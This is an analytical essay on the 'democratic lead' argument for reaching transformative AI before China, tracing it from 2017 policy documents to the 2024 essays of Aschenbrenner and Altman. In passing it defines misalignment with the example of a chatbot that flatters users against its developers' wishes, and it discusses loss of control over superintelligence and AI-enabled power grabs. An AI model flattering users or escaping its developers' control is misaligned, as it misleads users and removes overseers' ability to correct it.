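# Does it matter whether a democracy or an autocracy reaches transformative AI first?

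## What does the claim about democracies and autocracies say?

The democratic-lead argument is that democracies must reach transformative AI before autocracies do, because the world would be much worse off if an autocracy got there first. Since 2024, people at American AI companies have made this argument in a series of essays and used it to defend policies, especially legal limits on selling advanced chips to China.

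The claim is that democracies and autocracies differ in whether anyone can stop the people who run a powerful AI system. If an elected government wants a system far more capable than any human to read every private message and list the people who dislike the president, a court can forbid it, a newspaper can find out, and voters can remove the government. If a ruling party gives the same system the same order in a country where it appoints the judges, censors the newspapers and cannot be voted out, those checks are missing. Until now, such a party has at least needed police officers and informers to do the work, and some of them do it slowly or reluctantly. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts great weight on the argument that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end that dependence.

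### The terms

Regime type refers to whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy. The criteria are competitive elections, civil liberties and limits on executive power. A state can meet one criterion but not another, and it can shift from one regime type to the other over time.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Two related terms are defined by ability rather than effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs.

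Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes transformative AI more practically, as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines this country with 100 million inhabitants, of whom ten million work on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, ten million on weapons research, and so on. This example makes it clear why people in national security care about the technology.

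A decisive advantage is a lead in power that rivals cannot resist or deter, even with nuclear weapons. Lock-in means that some state of affairs, such as one party's rule, becomes permanent or nearly so. Lock-in can happen without a decisive advantage, since a regime might use AI to make itself impossible to remove at home while its neighbours can still defend themselves.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI. A chatbot that flatters users against its developers' wishes is misaligned, but the developers have not lost control of it, because they can still retrain it or switch it off.

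### Three claims that travel together

People who argue about this often run three claims together:

- The winner's regime matters.
- It matters more than the other things at stake, such as war or loss of control.
- It justifies racing, which means building as fast as possible and accepting extra danger in order to finish ahead.

Someone can believe that the winner's regime matters and still oppose racing. Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, but they advise the United States against a race because it might lose, the contest might set off a war, and hurried developers might lose control of the AI.

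Amodei fears a Chinese lead as much as anyone in the industry does, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead of China and accepts that this limits how far they can slow down. So he thinks the winner's regime matters enough to justify holding a lead, but not enough to justify developing AI as fast as possible.

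Some people also take the reverse position and argue for racing without any premise about democracy. Kumari quotes President Trump as opposing a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". As stated, that reason doesn't depend on democracy, and an official in Beijing could use the same words. Much American talk of an AI race is likewise about which country wins, so showing that autocracies would misuse AI neither supports nor weakens it.

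Some writers contest even the modest claim that the winner's regime matters. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post whose title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and the US government, complains that supporters treat the claim as an axiom. The post comes from a citizen of neither country who wonders what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. This is a fair question, because elections and courts protect a country's own citizens first, and someone in Jakarta can't vote an American president out. Supporters need a further reason to think that a democracy with overwhelming power would treat foreigners better than an autocracy would.

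*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, another forum post, takes a more moderate position. It tentatively predicts that China might become less repressive if it controlled the future, though power would probably stay with one or a few party leaders. On that view, the winner's regime matters, but the gap between outcomes is smaller than the one between freedom and a permanent police state. The size of the gap determines whether any extra risk is worth taking. In formal models of technology races, this gap is called enmity, meaning how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely, compared with a disaster for all.

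### Who would the winner be?

"A democracy wins" can describe at least four situations.

In the simplest case, a state runs the leading project itself, as the United States ran the Manhattan Project. If officials obey the state's constitution, it directly affects what happens to the AI.

The winner could also be an alliance. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and each keep authority over their own affairs. He would start with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet the coalition's standards. Such a winner has no single regime type, and its conduct would depend on its rules and its strongest member.

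Companies currently build the most capable American systems, so the winner might be a firm operating under a democracy's laws. The argument fits this case badly, because nobody elects a chief executive. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a privately developed AGI would by default answer either to the company's chief executive, which would make de facto autocracy likely, or to its governance structure, in which case the chief executive could still outwit the board or collude with it. Forethought therefore weakly favours a government-led project. Amodei concedes much of the worry about firms like his own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

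Finally, a leader or small group inside a government might take the AI for themselves in a power grab, which means seizing a state outside lawful limits. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but Amodei points out that an automated drone army might not. The country might then stop being a democracy soon after reaching transformative AI first.

*Beating China to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this line of thought furthest. It sets aside loss of control by assuming that the AI is faithful to at least one human, then considers possible arrangements of power one at a time. If a single person commands the only superintelligence, that person's character matters most, and character varies far more within each country than between them. If several projects reach about the same level, being first brings no lasting benefit. If attack ads and foreign manipulation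 overwhelm elections, the essay weakly favors a Chinese winner, because China's professional elite would be harder to sway. It clearly favors an American winner mainly if governments carry on much as before, which it rates as the least likely case.

The exercise is useful because it separates which country has the AI from who controls it. The essay's reassurance about a single ruler is harder to accept, because it depends on a guess that most leaders who are not psychopaths, once secure, would use near-absolute power mostly to help people. Its example of a fairly non-psychopathic leader is Deng Xiaoping, but one reader replied that Deng had approved the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters. If decent-seeming leaders do such things to keep their party in power, courts and elections are worth having even when the leader seems decent.

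### Why the debate is about the United States and China

The argument applies to any democracy or autocracy, but in practice it concerns the United States and China, because only they have companies near the frontier. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing the most advanced models, and its ruling party as the head of the largest authoritarian state structure on Earth. Amodei, in the essay that Axios quotes, calls China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But critics of the argument focus on the same two countries, and nobody in this debate proposes a third contender.

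Narrowing the claim to the United States and China turns a general claim about regime types into a judgement about two governments, and the claim and the judgement are easy to confuse. Someone may distrust the Chinese government because of its foreign policy, such as its threats against Taiwan, and would also distrust an elected government that made the same threats. Someone else may believe in democracy but doubt that the United States will remain a good example of it. With one main example of each regime type, it is very hard to tell what is due to the regime and what is due to the country.

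### Five premises

The full argument depends on five premises:

1. The first to reach transformative AI gains a decisive or at least a lasting advantage.
2. An autocracy could be first.
3. An autocracy's win would be much worse than a democracy's.
4. The winner controls its AI.
5. The democracy that wins stays a democracy.

The argument has its full force only if all five premises are true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. This doesn't refute the argument, because any long enough list of uncertain conditions gives a small number, and a one-in-three chance of a permanent world dictatorship would still be worth effort to prevent. But someone who is fairly sure of every premise should be much less sure of the conclusion, and people who make the argument in public rarely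 sound that unsure.

Supporters describe the advantage of arriving first in dramatic terms. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the country that was behind. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Anthropic itself describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, in which adoption across the economy and sales abroad count alongside the quality of the models. That is easier to believe, but it removes some of the urgency, because a country that comes second for a year or two can recover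 if nobody wins for good.

Whether an autocracy could be first depends largely on compute, the specialised chips and processing that AI models run on. Anthropic says that American models are at least several months ahead by current estimates, and that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But it warns that Chinese laboratories could catch up by 2028 if they keep getting around the export controls and copying American models. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible with tighter rules. A safer lead weakens the case for hurrying, so a supporter of both the controls and maximum speed needs to explain why the controls would not be enough.

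The premise that an autocracy's win would be much worse than a democracy's is a comparison, so evidence about one side can't settle it. Anthropic cites surveillance in Xinjiang, which shows how the Chinese government already uses AI on people under its rule. It does not show how either the Chinese or the US government would treat the rest of the world if it had a decisive advantage.

The claim assumes both that arriving first brings an advantage and that the winner will control its AI, and these premises are in tension. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression and defend themselves. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. The premises could both be true, since a very powerful system could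 turn out to be obedient. But the capabilities that make a system more formidable to a rival also make it more dangerous to its owner if it is misaligned, so supporters of the claim need to assume the same level of power when they discuss safety as when they discuss China.

People who make this argument say the least about its last premise, that the winning democracy stays a democracy, although Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to propose banning fully autonomous weapons at home. Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. If that happened, an autocrat would control superintelligence even though a democracy had won the race.

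## Where did the framing come from, 2017 to 2022?

The democratic-lead argument combines two bodies of writing that had little to do with each other before 2023. National security writers in Washington wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in technology, and by 2021 they were calling this a contest between political systems, though they seldom thought about AGI. Researchers on AI risk focused on AGI and the danger of racing to build it, but most took little interest in what kind of government the competitors lived under.

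### Two announcements in 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. A group of China specialists translated it within days (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to grow from over 150 billion yuan in 2020 to over a trillion in 2030. It also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips.

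Much of the plan concerns the economy and public services, including smart orchards and sensors for the elderly. But the State Council also wanted AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which it thought would help keep society stable. It wanted video analysis and biometric identification for public security, and asked civilian researchers to contribute to military command systems and equipment. It encouraged Chinese companies to lead the writing of international technical standards. Surveillance, military power and standards became the main American worries over the next five years.

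The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition, but the rivals it had in mind were "the world's major developed countries", whatever their form of government. It did praise the socialist system for concentrating resources on large projects, but that is a claim about efficiency and doesn't imply that other countries should adopt the system.

Six weeks later, Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a talk broadcast live to 16,000 schools. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he told them, in WIRED's version, reproduced in CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race*. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 Texas National Security Review article, credits the remark with moving AI to the forefront of international politics. Putin also said that nobody should have a monopoly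 on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge with other nations, as Amwal Al Ghad's *Putin* reported, but this part got much less attention.

Some people thought WIRED read too much into Putin's talk to schoolchildren when its headline announced a "new global arms race". AIwire's *Putin* (2017) pointed out that his "leader" could be a company or a region as well as a country. A later post on an LSE blog suggested that he might have meant new leaders in business and society, but that is a generous reading, since his sentence was about ruling the world. On any reading, Putin made only one of the five claims that the democratic-lead argument needs, which is that whoever arrives first gains an enormous advantage. He didn't say that it mattered whether the leader was a democracy.

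### From American leadership to "techno-democracies"

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859—Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2019. In it, he told agencies to give priority to AI research, protect American technology from foreign acquisition, and plan for American leadership in technical standards. The order describes the stakes mostly as economic growth and national security. It names no rival country and refers only to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", but GovLoop's *Trump Executive Order*, a news article from the time, presented it as an answer to China's progress.

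The phrase "American values" appears four times in the order, each time beside civil liberties and privacy. Most of these uses concern limits on how Americans themselves may use AI. For example, officials drafting rules for AI applications had to consider how to encourage innovation while upholding those values. One other sentence describes American leadership as important for shaping AI around the world in line with "our Nation's values". This is closer to the later argument, but it refers to the values of one nation, not of democracies in general. Those values can also change with the politics of the day. In *Executive Order 14179—Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

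The language shifted from the nation to the political system in 2020. In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Cohen and Fontaine (2020) observed that democracies had seemed to be winning at the start of the digital age, but argued that autocracies had since caught up and that China was now an American peer. They thought democracies still had an advantage in their long experience of working together, so they proposed a group of democracies called the T-12. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020), the Washington think tank that Fontaine runs, explained the proposal at an event in October 2020. In a separate proposal that month, CNAS (2020) recommended an alliance of ten countries and the European Union.

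These ideas quickly reached the government. In October 2020, Brandt, Hanlon and colleagues wrote a report for a task force of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that studies how autocracies interfere with democracies. Avril Haines co-chaired the task force, and its members included Fontaine, Jake Sullivan, Kurt Campbell and Tarun Chhabra. Within months, Joe Biden had made Haines his director of national intelligence and Sullivan his national security adviser, and Campbell and Chhabra had joined Sullivan's staff.

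The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China’s Digital Rise* objected that a club of ten or twelve rich democracies would shut out Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where Chinese and Western technology were competing for customers. *The Fall and Rise of Techno Globalism* (2021) warned against abandoning a global internet for rival clubs of "techno-democracies or techno-autocracies". Both objections also apply to the later proposals for an AI coalition.

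### The National Security Commission on AI

The most detailed official statement of the new view came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was his deputy. The fifteen commissioners voted unanimously for their 756-page report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The members listed in NSCAI's *Final Report* include Andrew Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Both companies sell computing to the government, so they could gain from the increased spending on it that the commissioners asked for.

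In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "the AI competition is also a values competition". They cited China's use of AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad. But they also warned that technology had already fuelled extremism in the United States and strengthened authoritarian governments, so they didn't assume it would favour democracies. They wanted democracies to write privacy protection into technical standards.

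The commissioners' clearest statement about regime type is in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the NSCAI report. They write that Chinese companies' achievements in language processing, facial recognition and mobile networks would not worry them as a security matter if China did not have "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". This gives two reasons for concern, the regime and the threat, and the commissioners do not say which would be enough to worry them. The essays of 2024 have the same ambiguity.

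NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, the chapter about allies, divides the authoritarian challenge into five parts:

- Chinese companies take market share from Western ones.
- Beijing gains leverage over countries that depend on Chinese-built infrastructure.
- Autocratic governments tighten their hold with digital tools.
- Elected governments are tempted to misuse the same tools.
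- Democratic allies drift apart and lose their influence over standards.

According to a note in the chapter, Chinese firms had supplied surveillance and "smart city" systems to hundreds of cities, many in developing countries. This list includes the danger to elected governments, which means that the commissioners thought AI could change a country's regime type.

Military power was the other main concern. Schmidt and Work expected AI to be among the first weapons countries use in future conflicts, and they wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* relayed the warning that China was the first challenger since the Second World War to threaten the technological dominance behind American economic and military power.

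The commissioners wanted a national technology strategy and a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president, to carry it out. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Funding for chip manufacturing was urgent because a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They also proposed an academy to train technologists for government and easier immigration for skilled workers.

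The commissioners called for an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries. Its members would agree on standards, share data and research, act together against censorship and the misuse of surveillance, and coordinate export controls and investment screening. A linked programme, the International Digital Democracy Initiative, would help other countries buy alternatives to Chinese infrastructure. Much of this resembles ordinary trade and aid policy. None of it requires one side to win permanently, and the commissioners explicitly opposed cutting all ties with China. They favoured "targeted disentanglement" in the most sensitive sectors and regular high-level talks with Beijing about emerging technology.

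The proposed coalition had a narrower purpose than the existing Global Partnership on AI. According to the same chapter, governments launched the partnership in 2020 to encourage responsible AI based on human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. Its members were the European Union and eighteen countries, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959. China did not belong, but the partnership's stated aim was to develop AI well, and it named no opponent. The commissioners supported the partnership and wanted American research institutes to work with it, but they also wanted a coalition that could compete.

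### From a summit to chip controls

President Biden held a Summit for Democracy in December 2021. Democracy Digest's *A ‘multilateral democratic counterweight’ to digital authoritarians*, published beforehand, reports that supporters hoped the summit would produce a democratic counterweight to authoritarian uses of technology. It also quotes writers in Foreign Affairs who feared that such initiatives might turn out to be "diplomatic busywork", because democracies disagreed about how to govern technology. The main concerns were again surveillance and censorship. At the summit, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced that they would use export controls to keep surveillance tools away from governments that abuse human rights.

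The export controls of 7 October 2022 had much larger effects. The US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated reasons were that China used advanced computing to speed up military decisions, abuse human rights, and develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Three weeks earlier, Sullivan had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in some technologies, including advanced chips.

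Cohen and Fontaine had argued that the strength of democracies lay in cooperation, but the United States adopted these rules alone. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, announced their own restrictions in 2023. The American rules also targeted compute, while most earlier proposals concerned standards, joint research and aid. When people later argued for a democratic lead in AGI, a policy that suited their argument was therefore already in place, although the officials who wrote it had given other reasons for it.

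### AGI before the merger

The documents of these years do touch on loss of control. China's plan calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", and lists "robot alienation" among the problems on which countries should cooperate. "Robot alienation" is obscure in English, but may refer to robots that turn against people. Two words in a long plan are limited evidence, but they do show that Chinese officials were willing in 2017 to name a shared danger of this general kind.

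The American documents covered the subject less. Trump's 2019 order doesn't mention AGI, and it defines "artificial intelligence," for budgeting purposes, as the full extent of federal investment in AI. Cohen and Fontaine were worried about technology that China already had. The Commerce Department and the founders of the Global Partnership gave reasons unrelated to AGI.

NSCAI's commissioners did consider more general systems. Their background chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, lists "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" last among five research frontiers, after such items as running AI on small devices. They also addressed safety, with chapters on autonomous weapons and on when operators can justifiably trust an AI system. The low priority they gave to general AI was normal for 2021. That year AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*,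 part of a Stanford study of the field, described all the leading applications as narrow. But the commissioners did notice one warning sign, remarking that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that write almost like humans. They cited the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Because AGI was peripheral, losing the contest meant something milder than it does in the essays of 2024. A country that buys a Chinese telephone network can replace it later, at great expense, and one that falls behind in military AI can try to catch up. These losses are serious, but they don't amount to lock-in and wouldn't justify much risk of a disaster for everyone.

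Writers on the risk of AGI, by contrast, usually left states out, although the term had a military origin. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 work on international security, which described machines that could replace human intelligence in "any phase of industrial or military operations". In the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013, the competitors are unnamed teams that can save time by neglecting safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project came close to AGI first and shared OpenAI's values and concern for safety. The charter does not specify which country the project should be in.

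There were exceptions. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, included durable totalitarianism among the extreme risks in his 2018 research agenda for AI governance. The same year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race between nations was itself dangerous. Still, it made sense for most risk researchers to ask how cautious a developer was before asking what kind of government it was under. If they were right that a careless winner could lose control of its AI, its country's form of government would make little difference.

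### How the two literatures merged

Security writers had previously imagined separate tools for tasks such as recognising faces and guiding drones. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could see one system write essays, explain tax rules and produce computer code, which made it easier to imagine a single system that might do nearly all cognitive work. Large language models also needed enormous numbers of the chips that the United States had just stopped selling to China.

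Forecasts of when AGI might arrive also became shorter, which mattered especially to governments because today's defence officials don't need to deal with a machine that might arrive in 2060. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop on security planning, concludes that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The US Defense Department plans its spending about five years ahead, so on that forecast AGI belonged in the current plan.

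Some people already knew both fields. Jason Matheny, an NSCAI commissioner, had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and later run a research agency for the American intelligence services. In 2022 he became head of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner, whose essays brought the combined argument to a wide audience in 2024, had worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI. People like these could explain AGI to officials and the officials' concerns about China to AI researchers.

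The change is visible in publications from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded in 2021 to continue the Commission's work. Writing about technology competition in general, the Project predicted that by 2030 the world would know whether free expression or censorship would prevail. It described defeat as a world in which an authoritarian state controls the digital infrastructure and the leading technology platforms. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (January 2025), was about winning an "AGI competition with China" and recommended programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

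The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had reached the same view two months earlier. According to MeriTalk, the first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was a change from 2021, when NSCAI's commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the space race to the moon and made recommendations suited to a long competition across the whole economy. The Manhattan Project had a single goal, and its leaders knew when they had reached it, so anyone who compares AGI to it is assuming that AGI also has a clear finish line.

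The two groups have also begun to discuss each other's fears. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a forum in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, which is known for warning about advanced AI. Participants considered AGI both as a matter of national security and as a global risk, according to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

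## How did the essays of 2024 argue that a democracy must be first?

The argument that a democracy must reach transformative AI first took its present shape in three texts from 2024. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a newspaper article in July, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its recommendation to Congress in November. Aschenbrenner makes most of the arguments, while Altman and the commissioners assume much of what he argues for.

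### Aschenbrenner's case

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, begins with the effect of superintelligence on the speed of research. He expects its owner to have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, he thinks they could make a century's worth of military progress in less than ten years, comparable to the twentieth century's change from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. He also expects robots to speed up manufacturing, so that the leading country might build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

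His main evidence that such a gap would decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. But the coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

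Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. That depends on how much superintelligence speeds up research. If each year brings ten years of progress, a country with a three-year lead would be about 27 years ahead by the time its rival has superintelligence too. If superintelligence only doubles the speed of research, the country would be three years ahead, which is not much of an advantage.

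Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons would not protect a country from a rival with superintelligence, although they now let it destroy an attacker's cities even if its army loses. The rival's better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, its mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and its robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improved themselves. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down.

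He also argues that China could win. He expected it to outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms, though many people in 2024 thought the export controls had ended its chances. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's version gave a third to a half as much performance for the money, and he thought China could afford the difference. He expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips would, and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

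Aschenbrenner called the number of chips China could make a critical open question, and the answer so far has favoured the United States. Anthropic's low estimates of Huawei's output suggest that China will find it hard to outbuild the United States. The danger of theft depends less on how many chips China can make. Aschenbrenner thought that Western algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that security at American companies was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal them. Spies could also steal a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and China could then skip the training.

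Aschenbrenner uses the term "authoritarian peril" for the danger that a dictator with superintelligence could never be removed. Like Anthropic, he expects machines to replace the human enforcers whom dictators have needed. Robots programmed to obey one person would not mutiny or join a rebellion, and AI systems could assess every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He also lists what the Chinese Communist Party has already done, including putting a million Uyghurs in camps and crushing freedom in Hong Kong. But he says he doesn't know the Party's intentions and allows that it might leave other countries alone.

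He believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can experiment and correct its errors. He says he fears dictators not just because "our values are better", but because a dictator with superintelligence could make his own errors permanent.

Someone who dislikes American values could accept this reason, but an American winner might fail the standard it sets. If an elected government used superintelligence to impose one plan on the world, nobody could correct its errors either. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and his only answer is the hope that Americans will rely on the wisdom of their constitution's authors.

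He calls the idea of a treaty with China "fanciful". The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept rules on safety and dangerous weapons, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Until then, he wants the United States to have a healthy lead, partly so that developers have time to slow down for safety.

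### Altman's two futures

In the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, Altman described two possible futures and wrote that "there is no third option," as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. In one future, the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian countries or movements use AI to strengthen and extend their power.

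Altman feared milder harms than Aschenbrenner did. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes his prediction that authoritarian regimes would keep AI's benefits for health and education to themselves, force American companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their citizens, and build cyberweapons. A government could do all of this without a decisive advantage. These worries are closer to those of national security writers in 2021 than to fears of world conquest.

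His policy list has four parts:

- Companies and the government should protect model weights and training data from hackers.
- The United States should build many more data centres and power plants.
- It should make clear rules for exporting chips and for foreign investment in AI.
- Countries should create new institutions for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses.

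OpenAI needs huge amounts of computing power, so it would benefit from the building programme whether or not democracy did. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also describes an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and the call for better security would make sense even to someone who distrusts OpenAI.

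The fourth item is hard to reconcile with the claim that there are only two futures. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and China joined in 1984. An AI agency built on that model would have autocracies among its members, which sounds like a third option. But Altman mainly wanted a coalition led by the United States, an idea Amodei developed that October under the name "entente".

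Altman also attributes the democracies' lead to their political system, which had left companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to innovate. If he is right, autocracies should find it hard to take the lead. He expected them to make up for this disadvantage by spending enormous amounts of money.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) used the argument to call for a new Manhattan Project. All twelve commissioners voted for the proposal, which would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts. The report also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

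Despite the name, private companies would do most of the work. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it would have to rely on contracts with industry, as the moon landings did. That leaves open whether the government or the companies would control the resulting AI.

The commissioners do not say clearly what the programme should build. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but the same sentence also requires AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as a typical human would meet the first standard but not the second, so the programme lacks the clear endpoint it needs.

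Their chapter on emerging technologies gives a general reason to hurry. They write that whichever country leads in technologies that reward the first mover will tip the balance of power in its favour. They don't show that AGI is such a technology. Their main findings on AI put the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power. The Chinese military projects they mention there, such as autonomous vehicles and data processing, fall well short of AGI.

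Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that there were risks to confront along the way. His preference between the two governments, which most Americans would probably share, doesn't address the danger of an AI that neither government can control.

### The argument in seven premises

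The three texts add two premises, the first and the last below, to the five that the democratic-lead argument always needs. No single text defends all seven:

1. Someone can build superintelligence, or something near it, within years. Aschenbrenner argues for this elsewhere in the series, and the commissioners assume it.
2. The first to build it gains a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner argues for this. The commissioners assert a weaker version, and Altman quotes Putin's remark about ruling the world.
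3. An autocracy could be first. Aschenbrenner argues for this in detail, while Altman points to how much autocracies are willing to spend.
4. An autocracy would use the advantage much worse than a democracy would. Aschenbrenner and Altman argue that autocracies would use it badly, but mostly assert that democracies would use it well.
5. The winner controls its AI. Aschenbrenner thinks this is uncertain and argues that a long lead would help. Kuiken's answer to Axios takes it for granted.
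6. The winning democracy stays a democracy. Aschenbrenner hopes so, but gives no argument.
7. No agreement could make the race unnecessary. Aschenbrenner argues for this, and Altman asserts it when he rules out a third option.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a purely selfish country could drop the fourth premise, since any rival with a decisive advantage would threaten it. But both the selfish and the democratic case for racing depend on the second premise, that coming first brings an advantage nobody else can resist.

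### Would being first be decisive?

The coalition's low casualties in the Gulf War are weaker evidence for this claim than they seem. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, argues in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that losses were so low because the coalition's greater skill and better technology reinforced each other. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, credits the training as well as the equipment of American and British ground troops, and thinks air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary". On either account, the same weapons would have achieved less against a better-trained army. Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that superintelligence would supply skill as well as weapons, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for that.

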